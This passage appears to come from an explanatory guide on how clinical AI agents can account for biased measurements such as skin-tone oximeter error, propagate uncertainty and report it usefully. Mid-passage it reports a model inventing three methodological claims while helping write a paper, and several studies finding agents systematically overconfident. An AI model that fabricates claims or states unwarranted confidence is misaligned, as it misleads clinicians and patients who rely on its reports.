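| 5% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5 | Blood test |
| 28% | 11.2 | 3.8 | 5 | Blood test |
| 57% | 22.8 | 6.7 | 5 | Doctor now |

The blood test is the best choice between 3.3% and 40%, and calling a doctor is the best choice above 40%. The man with a reading of 95 should get a blood test, and if he is breathing fast, the agent should call a doctor.

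To check a biased measurement, an agent needs a second one with a different source of error. Lin and colleagues list repeated queries among the remedies for an unreliable tool, but a second reading from the same pulse oximeter has the same bias. For blood oxygen, the agent should ask for an arterial sample, and for a drug dose, it could ask for a cystatin C test. No test would show which lung function equation is right for this man, so a doctor has to decide what goes on the disability form.

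A better measurement is worth taking only if its result could change what happens next. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about agents in general, arguing that the chance of failure matters less than the "intervention advantage", the gain from stepping in now compared with carrying on. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that clinical agents work alone while uncertainty is low and call in a person when a lot has built up. However, even a very uncertain measurement needs nobody's attention if every plausible value leads to the same action.

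### Step 5: Report the error and its effect

An agent that has done all this can still waste the work by reporting only the numbers. The table compares a report of the numbers alone with one that also gives the likely error, its direction and its effect on the decision.

| Bare value | Value with its likely error |
|---|---|
| SpO2 95%, normal. | The home oximeter shows 95%, but it tends to read high on dark skin. The chance that his true level is 92% or lower is about 28%. He needs an arterial blood test today. |
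| eGFR 20.8, above transplant limit. | eGFR is 19.1 by the current equation. The laboratory's 20.8 included the old race coefficient, which made it too high. He meets the limit for the transplant waiting list. |
| FEV1 83% of predicted, normal. | FEV1 is 2.5 liters, down from 2.8 two years ago, so he needs further lung tests. It is 83% of predicted by the laboratory's equation and 78% by an average one. A doctor must choose which to enter on the disability form. |

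A general warning is much less useful. BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* (2026) reports on an editorial that advises doctors to interpret readings for patients with darker skin "with care and caution". The advice is sound, but a nurse who sees a reading of 95 still doesn't know whether to order a test.

Each number in the report should also link to its source. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which is a pointer the model supplies, from a "receipt", which is a pointer somebody else can check against a stored file. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while helping with his paper, combined accurate tables with three made-up claims about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. Checking for receipts would have exposed those claims, but it would not expose a biased oximeter, because the stored file would contain the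 same reading of 95. The link should therefore lead to the reliability record as well.

### Carrying uncertainty from one step to the next

The blood test may come back hours later, when the same agent or a different one is working from a summary of the morning. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LProp* that later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a fact if an earlier step passes on its result without the uncertainty. A single confidence score does not solve this, because an agent that inherits "95%, confidence 0.7" cannot tell whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower, or which alternative to test.

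Shi and colleagues therefore pass on a list of possible answers, each with a weight and some of the model's internal activity related to it. When new evidence arrives, a small trained program revises the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(adjustment for the new evidence)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule if the adjustment is the logarithm of how likely the evidence would be under each answer. In tests with two small models on four sets of questions, the method separated right from wrong answers better than four other methods in all eight combinations. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the next best method. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so it does not work through ordinary paid interfaces to closed models.

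Two earlier methods, SAUP and UProp, have similar limits. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains that SAUP weights the uncertainty of each step by its context, while UProp separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), both need repeated sampling, token probabilities or labelled training data, which are usually unavailable in practice. In a simpler method, the agent writes its confidence and a short explanation into the history it reads at later steps, without extra model calls. Shi and colleagues object that such notes can go out of date. If each note includes a time and a source, the agent can at least discover at a later step that a note is out of date.

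In a clinic, the list of alternatives can be ordinary data, such as a 28% chance that the true saturation is 92% or lower and a 72% chance that it is higher. Lin and colleagues discuss a proposal that every component of an agent should report a probability distribution like this, and found no system in their collection of 120 papers that does. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system, Decision2Care, that partly does this by returning a probability for every option at each decision instead of writing its choice as text. Its developers chose this design because a written explanation may leave out the findings that led to a decision. They ran the system on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases.

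### Models' stated confidence

Agents' confidence on long tasks has been far from calibrated, which is a problem for the much simpler method of asking the agent how sure it is. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence was 77% halfway through a task and still 65% at the end, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents that succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks all overestimated their chances. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested on 1,140 programming tasks was overconfident, although the gap between confidence and success seemed to be shrinking in successive Claude models.

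Newer models differ widely in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In the test by Sánchez, when the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 83% of the time. When Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 95% of those answers were right. Both models have since had successors. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, 72% of all six models' wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more. That share is partly due to the grader rejecting some correct answers for their wording, and the provisional revised marking lowers it to about 50%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that two were better calibrated than a human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

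Training can improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains on 16 benchmarks after a training stage that teaches models to use the whole range of confidence values. An agent's past results may predict its success better than its stated confidence does. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated an agent's chance of success from earlier tasks. On AppWorld, a set of tasks where failures leave no visible trace, these estimates separated successes from failures with an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the model's stated confidence.

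A reliability record applies the same idea to an instrument, where it is needed more because even a perfectly calibrated model can only estimate the uncertainty in its own knowledge and reasoning. The error in an oximeter reading arises outside the model, and Lin and colleagues note that the model cannot estimate it by introspection. Ordinary code should therefore do the arithmetic in steps 2 to 4, using the error rates in the record, and the language model should turn the result into sentences.

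### Whether to adjust for group

Using an error rate specific to darker skin makes the agent's estimate more accurate, but it also means treating two patients with the same reading differently because of their skin color. American medicine has just spent years removing a similar adjustment, based on race, from kidney tests. The kidney adjustment made Black patients wait longer for care, whereas this one would get them a blood test sooner. Even so, an adjustment that helps a group on average can still be wrong for many people in it.

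Race is a poor basis for the adjustment because light absorption depends on skin pigment. Suppose 60% of the patients whom a hospital records as Black have dark skin, and the oximeter misses 30% of low-oxygen cases in those patients and 7% in the rest. An agent that knows only the recorded race has to use the average miss rate of 21%, so after a reassuring reading it estimates a 4% chance of low oxygen for every Black patient. The true chance is 6% for those with dark skin and 1.5% for the others. In another group where only 10% have dark skin, the agent would estimate 1.9% for everybody and skip the blood test, even for dark-skinned patients, whose chance is still 6%.

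**Measured skin tone** avoids most of this. In EXAKT, the typical standard error of a patient's skin-tone measurement was 3°, which is small compared with the 90° difference between the typical light and dark patients. But Martin and colleagues note that skin tone has no gold standard, that measurements vary by body part, and that clinics without a spectrophotometer need a reliable alternative. Skin tone is also useful only together with the device's error rates, because the five oximeters differed so much.

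**Repairing the instrument** would remove the need for an agent to model and report its bias. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* cites a simulation in which the size of an oximeter's bias depended on the width of the band of light it emits. Laser diodes emit almost a single wavelength, so they should reduce the bias. Manufacturers could also build a skin-tone correction into the device, an approach that *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* evaluates in computer simulations of light in skin. If they do, the reliability record will need another field for corrections already made, because an agent that corrected the reading again would make the patient look sicker than he is.

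**A uniform safety margin** needs no information about the patient. The clinic could assume the higher miss rate for everyone, but this would require many extra blood tests. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have dark skin. With the example's rates, 161 of them get a reassuring reading, and about 10 of those have low oxygen. Of the 800 with lighter skin, 614 get a reassuring reading, and about 9 of those have low oxygen. Testing everyone with a reassuring reading would take about 17 blood tests per case found in the first group and 68 in the second. The Intensive Care Society's *NIHR pulse oximetry study* (2026) notes that patients with lighter skin are already more likely to receive unnecessary intervention. A smaller margin would require fewer tests and could still catch most of the missed patients, because their readings are just above the alarm level.

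It is probably best to repair or replace the device where possible, and otherwise to use measured skin tone with the device's own data. If nobody has measured the skin, adding a small margin for everyone is better than guessing skin tone from race. Hospitals should still keep race in their records for audits, because researchers could not have found the gap without it. Step 3 also narrows the dispute, because at a reading of 95 the man needs a blood test with either miss rate, so the agent does not have to know his skin tone.

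This order does not apply to the other two results. For kidney function, the better remedy is to add cystatin C, which does not require knowing the patient's race. For lung function, there is no measured error to adjust for.

### Alarm fatigue, missing data and unread reports

Staff who receive too many warnings stop reading them. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) cites studies of decision support in which users either ignored the system's output or accepted too much of it. An agent that attached a caution to every oximeter reading would make this worse. The agent should mention an error only when it could change the decision, and keep the rest in the record. At the rate that Guo and colleagues measured, 1,000 reliable readings would still lead to about 36 needless checks, which a large hospital might find too many.

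The more serious difficulty is that error rates by group often don't exist. The systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy* rated 28 of 44 studies of oximeters and skin tone as at high risk of bias. Manufacturers hold much of the rest of the data, and Martin and colleagues want all performance data made available to users. Until then, an agent can work with a range. The five devices in EXAKT missed between 7.6% and 62.2% of cases in patients with darker skin. If the agent knows only that a patient has one of these devices, the chance of low oxygen after a reading above the alarm level is between 1.6% and 12%. That range includes the 3.3% limit, so the easiest next step is to ask the patient to read out the model number on the clip. If the range still includes the limit after that, the agent should order the blood test or ask a person. For many devices it will have to do this often,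 and the method will then be useful mainly for showing which data are worth collecting.

Doctors may also skip a report full of qualifications. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025), clinicians who tried a system that explained heart failure risks generally liked the explanations, but found some of those for complex cases too long or unnecessarily detailed. A report can put the action first ("blood test today"), then give the reason in one sentence. The examples in step 5 are still about six to eleven times as long as the bare values, and no study cited here has compared the two kinds of report among working nurses or doctors.
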